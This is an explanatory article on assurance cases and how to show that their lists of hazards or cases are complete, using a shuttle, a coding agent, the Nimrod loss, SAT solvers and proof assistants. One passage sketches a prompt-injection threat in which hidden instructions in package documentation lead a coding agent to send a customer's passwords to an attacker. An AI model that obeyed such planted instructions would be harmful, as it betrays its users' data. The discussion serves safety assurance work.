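# Checking whether assurance cases for AI systems cover every safety-relevant situation

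## Assurance cases and the claim that every situation is handled

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. When the property is safety, engineers usually call the case a safety case. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms, military aircraft, cars and medical devices, and AI developers have started to write them. The reader is typically a regulator or customer deciding whether the system may go into service.

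In most assurance cases, the team lists the things that could go wrong, shows that the system handles each one, and concludes that the system is safe. This conclusion follows only if the list is complete, which is hard to show because anything missing from the list may be something nobody on the team has thought of.

### Where the practice came from

Safety cases developed largely in Britain and largely after accidents. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The nuclear industry came first, with a licensing regime under the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 that required safety cases, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft. Most other British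 workplaces still had piecemeal rules, written by regulators after each accident to prescribe a particular fix. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 replaced much of this with goals and left operators to show how they met them. Piper Alpha killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry into it led to the offshore safety case regulations of 1992. Military aircraft followed in 2002.

In civil aviation, the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make the safety argument for their own part. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this works because commercial flying takes place in a clearly defined and stable context. Military flying lacks that context, so a single case has to cover much more varied use.

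Assurance cases are attractive because they can deal with novelty. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that prescriptive codes are based on lessons from earlier accidents and designs. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit reason why meeting them should be enough. An assurance case has to give that reason. Rushby writes that, in the limit, this requires thinking of every circumstance the system will meet and everything that could go wrong, which are potentially infinite spaces to explore with finite resources.

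### The parts of the argument, and two ways of drawing them

An assurance case has a top-level claim, which is a statement the case must establish. Below it, each argument step justifies a claim using narrower statements (subclaims), evidence such as test results and reviews, or both. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by members of a British network of safety engineers, adds that a case should state its assumptions explicitly and justify its choice of top-level claim and method of reasoning.

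A decomposition is a step that replaces one claim with several subclaims. In Rushby's example, engineers show that an aircraft component is safe in the air, safe on the ground, and safe in the transition between the two. Together, these subclaims show that the component is safe, provided there are no other modes. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call a premise such as the absence of other modes a side-claim. They want the subclaims and the side-claim together to entail the parent claim deductively. If a step doesn't meet this standard, they want it marked as inductive and treated with special care.

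Other writers call the linking premise a warrant, after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who analysed everyday argument in the 1950s. Hawkins builds on Toulmin, but Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field is unfortunate, because Toulmin had contested subjects such as ethics in mind and stopped separating the form of an argument from its subject matter. This disagreement matters less for the completeness of a list, since under either scheme somebody has to write down why the subclaims together establish the claim.

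Engineers mostly diagram these arguments in either Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation, from the firm Adelard, or Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. In GSN, a claim is a "goal", a "strategy" node shows how the subgoals support it, a "solution" node points to the evidence, and "context" nodes define the terms. CAE diagrams look much the same, apart from the shapes and the direction of the arrows.

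More importantly, CAE emphasizes the written justification of each step, while GSN emphasizes the overall structure. CAE's standard building blocks come with the side conditions under which a decomposition is valid. GSN's reusable patterns cover whole arguments, which makes their assumptions harder to state, so they come with critical questions instead. Rushby also found that the meaning of GSN's context nodes was still disputed. CAE therefore provides a clear place to state a completeness premise, while in GSN it is easy to leave the premise inside a context node that looks like a definition.

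### From "safe" to "each identified hazard is controlled"

Hawkins works through a simplified safety case for an insulin infusion pump. A hazard, roughly, is a condition that could lead to harm, and his first level of argument looks like this:

- Goal: the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- Context: "adequately safe" means that the risk from *all* hazards is as low as reasonably practicable.
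- Strategy: argue over the *identified* credible hazards, meaning those in the hazard log.
- Subgoals: the risk of low blood sugar is adequately addressed; so is the risk of high blood sugar; so is the risk of infection.

The definition refers to "all" hazards, but the strategy refers only to "identified" ones. The full argument is that every hazard in the log is under control and every hazard of the pump is in the log, so every hazard of the pump is under control. The second premise is the side-claim, which has no box of its own in the diagram. It is an informal version of the covering condition, which requires every member of the situation space (all the situations the safety claim is about) to fall under at least one item of the case list.

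In real assurance cases, it is easy to mistake a claim about identified hazards for a claim about all hazards. Tim Kelly of the University of York, in an article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises, warned about diagrams that contain the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" with the hazard log as support. The claim may be true, but it covers only the hazards recorded in the log.

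Hawkins's answer is to have the developers themselves look for challenges to the argument after each level of decomposition. Other authors call such a challenge a defeater, meaning a specific doubt that, if it stands, removes the support for a claim or a step. Hawkins distinguishes rebuttal, which gives a reason to think a claim is false, from undercutting, which attacks the link between a claim and its support. For example, suppose the claim "all threats have been identified" rests on a brainstorm guided by keywords. Finding a threat that is not in the register rebuts the claim, while arguing that brainstorming is a poor method only undercuts it.

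The pump's developers raise the general doubt that the hazard log may be incomplete, and they also find a specific hazard missing from it. Earlier pumps had caused allergic reactions to their materials, but the log has no entry for this. Adding one fixes that gap but doesn't resolve the general doubt. If anything, the discovery should strengthen the doubt, because the process that produced the log has now failed once. To address this doubt, Hawkins proposes a separate "confidence argument" about how the team compiled the log and a scheme for reporting new hazards once the pump is in use. Neither proves that the log is complete. The confidence argument is indirect evidence, and the reporting scheme may reveal some hazards only after patients have been exposed to them.

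A developer can also address a missing case by ruling it out of scope. In Hawkins's threat example, the developers answer the unlisted threat by arguing that it is unrealistic in the system's operating environment. That is a legitimate reply if it is true. The words "for routine use" limit the scope for the pump in the same way, but somebody must then show that hospitals really do use the pump routinely. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow a doubt that nobody can refute to stay in the finished case as a residual risk, provided the people who decide on deployment can see it there and judge it negligible.

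### Two systems and three kinds of coverage failure

How much scope-narrowing can achieve depends heavily on the system. Two invented ones will serve as examples from here on.

An automated shuttle carries passengers along a fixed route of a few kilometres between a railway station and a hospital. Its developers can write down its operational design domain, the conditions under which it is meant to operate: this route, below 30 km/h, in daylight, with no snow or ice. They can also walk the route, photograph every junction and ask the bus drivers what goes wrong there.

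The other is a general-purpose coding agent, a language model with tools. It reads a customer's files, runs commands, installs software packages and looks things up on the web, and its task is whatever the customer asks for. Here "the conditions under which the system is meant to operate" include almost anything people do with computers. Its developers therefore tend to organise the analysis around threat models, which describe how a particular harm could come about, including the actors, steps and capabilities needed. For example, an attacker hides instructions in the documentation of a popular package, and the agent reads them while installing it and then sends the customer's passwords to the attacker's server.

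For both systems, coverage can fail because a situation is missing from the list, so nobody examines it except by luck. The shuttle's developers thought of pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans, but not of roadworks that send oncoming traffic into the shuttle's lane. The agent's developers thought of malicious users and poisoned web pages, but not of two agents that overwrite each other's work in the same repository.

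Unrepresentative samples are a separate problem, and adding items to the list does not fix it. The shuttle's hazard log may include "pedestrian steps into the road" and record five hundred successful trials for it. If all five hundred used an adult-sized dummy on a dry afternoon, they are weak evidence about a child running out from behind a bus in heavy rain, even though the item includes that case. The log entry would not show this gap. The gap tends to be wider for the coding agent, because a single item such as "user asks for something harmful" covers a huge range of phrasings, languages and ways of disguising the request.

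The developers' description of the world, from which they drew the list, can also be wrong. The shuttle's map might leave out a service gate through which delivery lorries enter the road, or the braking distances might come from the design sheet when the brakes are worn. The agent's developers might believe that its test environment has no connection to the internet when a forgotten proxy server provides one. The conclusion can then be false even if the list is complete relative to the description and every item has been carefully tested in a setting built to match. Checking the list against the description won't find the error, so somebody has to inspect the actual road or network.

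### The Nimrod safety case

Real safety cases also have omissions of this kind. The Military Aviation Authority lists faults that Britain's Health and Safety Executive has found in the poorer safety cases it reviews, including failure to identify, and therefore to study, major hazards. The best-documented instance is probably the safety case for the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230, finished in 2005. The aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died.

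Charles Haddon-Cave QC investigated the loss and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The fuel left through a blow-off valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. There it reached the cross-feed duct, a pipe carrying very hot air. On this account, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, so a search only for component failures could have missed the danger.

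BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and then the Ministry of Defence's project team for the aircraft prepared the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, records that BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". H73, the fire hazard from the hot cross-feed duct, was in both groups, so it had been identified but not fully assessed. When the project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

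The list did omit the route by which the fuel most likely reached the pipe. The Military Aviation Authority writes that the analysis failed to identify the risk from a blow-off valve just forward of the bay. The analysts could have found this risk, because crews had already seen fuel leave that valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further aft.

Other errors concerned the aircraft itself. The authors of the safety case:

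- credited the zone with a fire detection and suppression system, when it had neither;
- wrote that the duct was in use only during engine start, when crews routinely used it throughout the flight to supply extra air conditioning;
- relied on insulation around the hot ducting that had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and in others did not exist.

These failures of description made the hazard look smaller than it was, even to a reader who found H73 in the log. The safety case also put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling (Haddon-Cave's second most likely source) at one in a million flying hours, citing in-service data. The review found about 30 such leaks a year in 1988 and roughly one a fortnight by 2006. The manual's account does not make clear how the safety case's figure was calculated, but the data sampled did not represent the fleet.

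The safety case was still approved. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that it was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had not been involved in the work. According to his executive summary, BAE Systems deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, and QinetiQ signed off without having read any of the company's reports. He thought these failures stemmed from a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

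People draw different lessons from this. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose criticisms Hawkins summarises, sees a problem in safety case practice itself, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that agrees with them. Haddon-Cave shares part of that worry and cautions that GSN diagrams in particular can become self-fulfilling. But he calls safety cases invaluable when used properly, and his review found that a competent one would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss. The record supports him at least in part, since the key facts about the valve, the duct and the leaks were available to anyone who asked the people who flew and repaired the aircraft.

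He also recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", and agreed with colleagues at York that the people writing them should argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe". This is a better starting point for them, but the logical gap remains, because "the risks" can only mean those somebody has identified, unless a further argument shows that there are no others.

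## When a split into cases is logically valid

The infusion pump's diagram left out the premise that the log contains every hazard of the pump. That premise has an exact counterpart in logic, which Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025) state in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* as part of a template for decomposition. They credit the template to earlier work by Viger and colleagues. Their article deals with families of similar products, but the template works just as well for a single system.

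### The covering condition

The template is for claims of the form "every situation in S has property P", where S is the situation space. The developers choose a finite number of cases, X₁ to Xₙ, each of which is a set of situations. For each case they show that everything in it has P. The step from these subclaims to the parent claim is sound if

S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ

which is the covering condition in symbols (⊆ means "is contained in", and ∪ joins sets together). A sound step is one where the parent claim is true whenever all the subclaims are true.

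The proof is short. Take any situation x in S. By the covering condition, x belongs to at least one case, say Xₖ. The subclaim for Xₖ is that everything in Xₖ has P, so x has P. Since x could have been any member of S, all of them have P. (In earlier work the same group had verified its framework in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.)

Suppose P is "the shuttle does not hit anyone" and the developers split the shuttle's route into junctions, stops, and the road between them. If one of the stops lies inside a junction, they will examine it twice, but the argument is still valid because the proof only needs x to be in *at least* one case. The cases can also extend beyond S. The developers could try to show that the shuttle is safe at every junction in the city, but that subclaim is harder to prove and might be false because of a tram crossing that the shuttle never uses.

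Suppose the turning circle at the hospital belongs to none of the three cases. All three subclaims can then be true and the shuttle can still hit someone there. The turning circle may be safe, but the argument gives no reason to think so, and more evidence about the junctions, stops and road won't give one either.

When S is finite and small, the developers can list its members and treat each separately. Murphy and colleagues give an example in which a search through a model of a system returns three alarm states, and each gets its own subclaim. To establish that the split covers every alarm state, the developers also have to show that the search query describes all of them and that the search engine returns everything matching the query. Murphy and colleagues make each of these a subclaim too.

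Their definition of a template also assumes that the covering condition is decidable, meaning that a definite procedure can determine whether it holds. This is reasonable when the shuttle's route is split by position on a map. For the coding agent, S contains every task a customer might give it, and nobody has described S precisely enough to check whether a list of cases covers it.

### The same condition as a side-claim

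In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0 (2020), the side-claim states this condition in ordinary language. They want evidence that the list of hazards or components is complete and that the claim "distributes" over its members, so that establishing it for each member establishes it for the whole. The template has this second property automatically, because "every situation in S has P" is already a statement about situations one at a time. Claims in English often lack it; for example, a program can be huge even if each of its modules is small.

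Both conditions go into the side-claim, which has the same logical role as the subclaims. But *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) keeps it separate because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt, and reviewers can examine them better when they are explicit.

Their 2025 report words the side-claim for a split into cases as "are these disjoint and complete?" Overlap does no harm to the proof, but they ask for disjoint cases because they also want to calculate how confident an assessor should be. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from a second hazard alone, and 10% from everything else. The assessor is 90%, 95% and 80% confident in the three corresponding subclaims. Weighting each confidence by its share of the risk gives 90.5%. If the cases overlapped, the shared part would count twice and this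 figure could be too high.

They then multiply by the assessor's confidence in the side-claim, say 99%, and get 89.6%. Doubt about unlisted hazards can affect this result only through the 80% for "everything else" or the 99% for the side-claim. The assessor has to choose both numbers without help from the formula.

### Seven days, if nobody waits

Some steps look like a split into cases but need a different side-claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, took a published safety argument about cyberattacks and expanded part of it with invented details. One of their claims is that it takes at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims support it, which Bloomfield and Rushby set out as follows:

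- monitoring detects any novel attack within one day;
- the developer updates the safety case within five days of detection;
- the system goes offline within one day of the safety case's main claim becoming false.

The times for the three activities add up to seven days (one, five and one), but the whole process also includes any waiting between them. If the monitoring team's report sits in an inbox for two days, all three subclaims can be true while the process takes nine days. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the activities follow one another "sequentially and without delay". The conclusion follows only with this premise, and stating it prompts reviewers to look for possible delays, for example by asking who is on duty at the weekend.

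The activities don't have to be sequential for the sum to hold, because overlap would only shorten the total. But a gap in time between them would invalidate the sum. The covering condition similarly allows cases to overlap but not to leave gaps.

The three subclaims, though, are stages that each depend on the one before, not separate cases. Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in detection, revision and removal at 48%, 81% and 56%. Since all three have to succeed, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the figures and get about 22%. An assessor who mistook the stages for three equally weighted cases would average the figures and get about 62% from a diagram that looks the same.

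### "Conventional", "novel" and other leftover categories

Barrett and colleagues expanded an argument from *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. It is a template for an "inability" argument, which tries to show that an AI system can't cause a particular harm. As Barrett and colleagues quote it, the top-level claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This splits into two subclaims. The first is that even without safeguards, the system would not help attackers who use conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

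If "novel" means "not conventional", splitting cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones covers all of them. Every attack either is conventional or isn't, so no discovery about cyberattacks could reveal a gap. But the split also contains no information about cyberattacks, so a developer could write it without knowing anything about them.

The difficulty moves into the second subclaim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* describes how to turn a worry into evidence by identifying risk models, deriving proxy tasks from them, choosing the evaluation settings, and connecting the results to the claim. This works for an attack that somebody has described, but nobody can derive a proxy task from an attack that nobody has thought of, and those attacks are all in the "novel" category.

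Developers can sometimes justify a claim about a leftover category. The shuttle's developers might list pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles, and then add "any other obstacle". They can support a claim about the last item if the shuttle brakes for everything above a certain size. The argument relies on a property that all members of the category share, so the developers don't need to know what the members are.

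The seven-day argument is an attempt to do this for novel attacks. Its premises are that the system will be offline within a week, whatever the attack is, and that the damage in a week will be limited. The evidence for the second premise is that no past novel attack caused losses of more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection. A side-claim then has to justify the step from past attacks to attacks that use AI. This seems to be the weakest point, since the past attacks were devised without such a system and are thin evidence about what attackers could do with one. The detection subclaim is also a problem because it covers *all* novel attacks, the category that the argument was meant to get around. Barrett and colleagues don't present their sketch as a strong argument, and they note that it considers only monetary harm.

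The split also no longer guarantees coverage if the second category has its own definition instead of including everything outside the first. For example, if "conventional" means "in the developers' risk models" and "novel" means "never seen anywhere before", an old technique that the developers forgot is neither. Readers could easily miss this gap because the two words sound like opposites.

While a case is still in development, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest handling an incomplete list more candidly, by adding an unsupported side-claim that reads "something missing here". The side-claim makes the step formally deductive and stays in the diagram as a reminder that work remains. It is as uninformative as "novel cyberattacks", but nobody will mistake it for a subject the developers have studied.

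### Claims that do not divide into cases

The template applies when the parent claim is about situations one at a time. Many safety claims are about a total instead:

- The limit is one serious accident in 100 years.
- Hazard A causes one in 150 years, and so does hazard B.

Each hazard is within the limit, but together they cause one accident in 75 years. The usual remedy is to divide the limit between the hazards so that the shares total no more than the limit. An accident that falls under both hazards is then counted twice, which is safe because it overestimates the risk, but a hazard missing from the list isn't counted at all. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly point out that small doubts remaining in a finished case can add up. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code analyser might be acceptable when a hundred are not.

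"Does not pose unacceptable cyber risk" is a claim about total risk, and two risks that are each acceptable could add up to an unacceptable total. The cyber template avoids this problem by making both subclaims absolute, because if the system gives no help with conventional attacks and poses no risk from novel ones, the total is zero. But absolute claims are hard to support. Barrett and colleagues consider a weaker kind, such as a claim that the probability of harm above a given size is no more than some percentage. If both branches of the argument allow some risk in this way, the two amounts have to be added together before they are compared with the acceptable level.

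Other harms come only from combinations:

- The shuttle stops in time on a wet road, and it stops in time with a full load.
- On a wet road with a full load, it does not.

Whether the list omits the combination of a wet road and a full shuttle depends on what the developers mean by "wet road". If they mean every wet-road situation, including those with a full shuttle, the list covers the combination and the subclaim about wet roads is false. If they had only an empty shuttle in mind, the case is really "wet road, otherwise normal", and the list omits the combination.

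Bloomfield and Rushby find the same problem in a split over two hazards, which seems to need only two cases. It needs at least three: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and both together. They add that a hazard might recur while the system is still dealing with its first occurrence. Ten hazards have 1,023 possible combinations, counting each hazard on its own, so developers who want to cover every combination need an argument that treats many of them at once.

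Some harms arise only from a combination of situations. Suppose the coding agent writes a password to an internal log in one session and publishes the log at the customer's request in another. If the members of S are single sessions and P is "this session alone causes no harm", P can be true of every session even though the two sessions together leak the password. The developers can fix this by making each member of S a whole history of use. The template then applies again, but S is vastly larger and much harder to divide into cases that anybody can examine.

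### Should every step be deductive?

Safety engineers disagree about whether an assurance case should aim for deductive steps. This matters for completeness because "we have dealt with these five hazards, so the system is probably safe" is an inductive step, and adding the premise "there are no others" makes it deductive.

In *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation*, Rushby (2013) defends deduction by distinguishing logic doubt, which is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from epistemic doubt, which is about whether the premises reflect accurate and complete knowledge of the system. Software that checks proofs can largely eliminate logic doubt, so human reviewers can concentrate on epistemic doubt. The premise "these are all the hazards" is subject to epistemic doubt. Its justification lies entirely outside the formal proof, and Rushby expects it to be a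 major part of the safety case.

He illustrates this with a control system that has three hazards, H1, H2 and H3. He enters the list as a premise in the proof checker PVS, adds premises about how the system handles each hazard, and proves that the system is safe. He then imagines reviewers who worry that H2 and H3 might occur together. The developers add this joint hazard to the list, along with a premise that handling H2 and H3 separately is enough to handle both at once. PVS again proves that the system is safe.

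Both proofs are correct, but the first relied on a list that lacked a hazard, and only a reviewer's question revealed the omission. The formal version still helps reviewers who distrust the new premise. They can remove it, see the proof fail, and know exactly what depends on it.

The opposing view, which Rushby attributes to a 2011 article by Hawkins and colleagues, is that safety arguments are inherently inductive. They provide strong evidence that the conclusion is highly probable but cannot prove that it is certain. This view is clearly right about the evidence that a list is complete. For most real systems, that evidence is that competent people used a respected method and found nothing more.

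An author can make any inductive step deductive by adding the premise "if these subclaims are true, so is the parent claim". This doesn't remove the doubt, but it puts it in an explicit premise that a reviewer can challenge. However, a valid argument looks like a proof, so a busy reader may trust the conclusion more than the weakest premise warrants. For splits into cases, the deductive form still seems better because it separates two questions that need different evidence: whether the system handles the listed hazards, and whether the list is complete.

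There is also some evidence that reviewers struggle with the logic itself. Rushby cites a study in which Greenwell and colleagues found logical fallacies in all three industrial safety cases they examined. Two reviewers read each case, and the flaws they found differed considerably. Machine checking could help with errors in reasoning, but a valid argument can still start from an incomplete list.

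The two camps differ less in practice than in their stated positions. Even Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps where these are "strictly necessary", and their 2025 method for calculating confidence allows the inference to be uncertain. In one example, an assessor is 80% confident in a subclaim and 90% confident in the side-claim, and discounts the inference by a further 5%, which leaves 68.4% for the parent claim. Barrett and colleagues expect most safety cases to mix both kinds of step. In their sketch, the seven-day sum is deductive, but one of its parts rests on a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure. Among the doubts they record is that staff might not follow the procedure under pressure.

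Even a fully deductive argument needs very strong premises. Barrett and colleagues calculated that, for a seven-component fragment of the cyber case, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component. They doubt that developers can be this confident when an assessment depends on uncertain future outcomes. The premise "there will be no other kinds of attack" depends on such outcomes.

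## Checking by machine that a list of cases is exhaustive

When developers can describe the situation space with a fixed set of variables, a program can check whether the list of cases covers every situation in that space. If the list has a gap, the program can often produce an example of a situation that the list misses. No program can check a prediction about what attackers will invent.

### The check, worked through for the shuttle

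The developers start by writing a formula S that is true in exactly the situations the safety claim is about. They then write a formula for each case, X₁ to Xₙ, which is true in exactly the situations that belong to that case. Finally, they give a solver this query:

S ∧ ¬X₁ ∧ ¬X₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Xₙ

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", so the query describes a situation that is in the space but in none of the cases. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of yes/no variables that make a formula true. If it finds some, they describe a missing case. If it proves that none exist, the list is exhaustive. It may also run out of time, in which case we still don't know whether the list is exhaustive.

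Suppose the shuttle's developers describe the road ahead with three yes/no variables: whether visibility is at least 200 m, whether the road is wet, and whether the shuttle has detected a pedestrian. Their list of cases is:

- visibility of at least 200 m;
- visibility under 200 m, with a pedestrian detected;
- visibility under 200 m, a dry road, and no pedestrian.

All eight combinations of the variables can occur, so S excludes nothing. To avoid the good-visibility case, the solver must set visibility to under 200 m. To avoid the pedestrian case as well, it must set "pedestrian detected" to false. It can then avoid the dry-road case only by making the road wet. So the solver returns low visibility, a wet road and no pedestrian.

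That is the only gap, since the good-visibility case covers four of the eight combinations, the pedestrian case two more and the dry-road case one more. The gap matters because a shuttle needs more room to stop on a wet road, and nobody has examined how fast it should go on one in fog before a pedestrian appears.

The developers add the missing combination as a fourth case and run the query again. This time the solver reports that no values satisfy it, so the list is exhaustive.

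Other solvers can handle numbers as well as yes/no variables, so they can catch gaps at the boundaries between cases. If one case covers visibility above 200 m and another covers visibility below 200 m, the solver returns exactly 200 m as a value that neither covers. Verifiers for small neural networks apply a similar idea to ranges of inputs.

### A failed detector

Suppose the pedestrian detector fails in fog while somebody is crossing a wet road. The variable "pedestrian detected" is false, so the situation falls under the case that the developers have just added. But they assumed the road was empty when they examined that case. The solver still reports no gap, because the formulas contain no variable for whether anybody is on the road.

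Whether the list omits this situation depends on what the developers meant, as with "wet road" in the example of the full shuttle. The check reports no omission in either case.

The developers can fix this by adding a variable for a person on the road and rewriting both "no pedestrian" cases to specify a road with nobody on it, which is the situation they actually covered. The solver then immediately returns the combination of low visibility, a person on the road and no detection. The difficult part, which somebody had to do for the solver, was realising that whether a person is present and whether the system detects one are different facts.

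The formula for S can hide gaps too. Solvers often return situations that cannot happen, and developers exclude these by adding rules to S. Each rule is a claim about the world. If the shuttle's developers had added the rule "the shuttle does not run on wet roads when visibility is under 200 m", their original list would have passed the check. But unless a dispatcher actually stops the service in such weather, the shuttle could still encounter situations missing from the list, and the solver would not find them.

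### Why a gap is easier to demonstrate than its absence

A missing case consists of one value for each variable. Anyone can check it by putting the values into the formulas and seeing that they satisfy S but none of the listed cases. But to confirm that a list is exhaustive, a solver has to rule out every combination of values. Thirty yes/no variables have more than a billion combinations, and 300 have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

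Solvers can rule out several combinations at once. In the shuttle example, setting visibility to under 200 m ruled out four. But no known method is fast for every list, and there is a theoretical reason to doubt that one exists. The search for a missing case is an instance of satisfiability, which is NP-complete. This means that a solution is quick to check, and that every other problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into satisfiability. A list is exhaustive exactly when no missing case exists, so checking exhaustiveness is coNP-complete, even if every case is a plain combination such as "low visibility, dry road, no pedestrian".

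If every exhaustive list had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the classes NP and coNP would be the same. Most complexity theorists think they are different. If they are, then in any proof system the length of the shortest proof for some lists grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the list.

This describes the worst case, and many practical lists are easy to check. The repaired shuttle list is a small decision tree. It branches on visibility, then on whether there is a pedestrian if visibility is low, then on the road surface if there is no pedestrian. Every branch ends in a case, so a reader can see from the tree's shape that the list is exhaustive. Lists are harder to check when several teams contribute cases that use different variables and overlap in irregular ways.

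### A proof with a million cases

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is an extreme example of this asymmetry from mathematics. It asks whether one can divide the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, which is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

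For 7,824, the proof is a suitable division, which a computer can check in a second. For 7,825, the proof had to rule out every division. It uses a formula with one yes/no variable for each number, which simplification reduced to 3,745 variables. A program then chose a number whose placement strongly affected the rest, considered both groups it could belong to, chose another number, and so on. This produced exactly one million subproblems, each defined by a "cube", a list of between 12 and 49 such choices.

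A solver split each of the million subproblems further as it worked and showed that none had a solution. This took about two days on 800 processor cores. The resulting proof was almost 200 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can reconstruct it.

Refuting the million subproblems proves the theorem only if they cover every possible division. Heule and colleagues checked this with the same kind of query as in the shuttle example. They gave a solver a formula describing a division that none of the subproblems covers. The solver showed that no such division exists and produced a proof that another program could check.

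*Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes an independent check with a formally verified program. It took 12 minutes to confirm that the million cubes cover the whole space and 2,608 days of computing time to confirm that none of them contains a solution. The coverage check was probably so fast because the splitting program had built the cubes as the branches of a tree.

The version with the numbers up to 7,824 also shows that a partial check may be of little use. Only one of its million subproblems has a solution. Somebody who examined a random 1% of them would have a 99% chance of missing it, and might wrongly conclude that no division exists.

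The independent check depends on the formula correctly representing the mathematical problem. This is a small worry here because the program that writes the formula has 19 lines of code, which a person can read. The definition of a Pythagorean triple is also complete, whereas the shuttle's developers have no complete definition of a road.

Heule and colleagues don't know whether a human-readable proof exists, but they can explain the last step. Every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 fits in neither group. But the enormous case analysis is the only known explanation for why those four numbers must be divided this way.

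### The Kepler conjecture and exhaustiveness checks in proof assistants

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal-sized balls in space is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales proved it by first showing that any counterexample would give rise to one of a finite list of graphs, which are networks of points and lines that record how neighbouring balls are arranged. He then ruled out each graph. A computer program generates the list, so a mistake in the program could leave a possible counterexample unexamined.

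In the Flyspeck project, Hales and his collaborators turned the whole argument into a formal proof. They used Isabelle, a proof-checking program like Lean, to prove that the enumeration produces every graph that meets the stated conditions. Heule and colleagues instead used an unverified program to make the split and then checked its output. The Flyspeck team also had to prove that every counterexample leads to such a graph. They could do this because balls and packings are mathematical objects, so the link between the subject and its description can also be proved.

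Proof assistants also routinely check much smaller lists of cases, whenever a user defines a function or writes a proof by cases. *Towards Extracting Explicit Proofs from Totality Checking in Twelf* (Wang and Nadathur, 2013) describes how this works in Twelf, a system for reasoning about logics and programming languages. The user supplies patterns, and Twelf checks whether every possible expression of the relevant type matches at least one.

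Suppose a type declares that an obstacle is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle, and that a vehicle is moving or parked. The user has written rules for pedestrians, cyclists and moving vehicles. The check goes as follows:

1. It starts with "any obstacle". No single rule matches everything of that description.
2. It splits "any obstacle" into the forms that the type allows: pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. Rules match the pedestrian and the cyclist, but none matches every vehicle.
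3. It splits "vehicle" into moving and parked. The parked vehicle has no rule, so the definition is incomplete.

A theorem guarantees that the rules cover the original description if and only if they cover all the parts it is split into. Types in Twelf can be much more complicated than this, because they can depend on values. Twelf has to solve equations between expressions to find out which forms are possible, and no general method can always do this. It therefore splits only where it can show that the equations have no solution or have one most general solution.

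Twelf's check doesn't produce a proof that another program could verify. Wang and Nadathur treat this as a shortcoming and give a method for turning the steps of the check into an explicit proof, for a restricted class of definitions. Lean likewise rejects a definition with missing cases and lists the missing ones. It also translates the definitions it accepts into a basic form that its small core program checks again.

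The same mechanism could help keep an assurance case up to date. If the developers add "animal" to the obstacle type, every definition that lacks a rule for animals fails the check until somebody writes one. But the check covers only the obstacles listed in the type declaration. Until somebody adds "animal", the definitions pass even if they have no rule for a deer on the road.

### Tools for assurance cases

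Several groups have built checks of this kind into software for writing assurance cases. A group at the University of Toronto that includes Torin Viger, Logan Murphy and Marsha Chechik uses Lean. *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases* (Murphy, Chechik and colleagues, 2021) presents a Lean theorem that a split into cases is deductive if it meets certain conditions, including completeness. The group's software also handles claims about the order of events. For example, a user can show that P always happens before R by showing that P happens before Q and Q before R. Users choose from about 30 such patterns without having to write Lean, and the software tries to find the proof.

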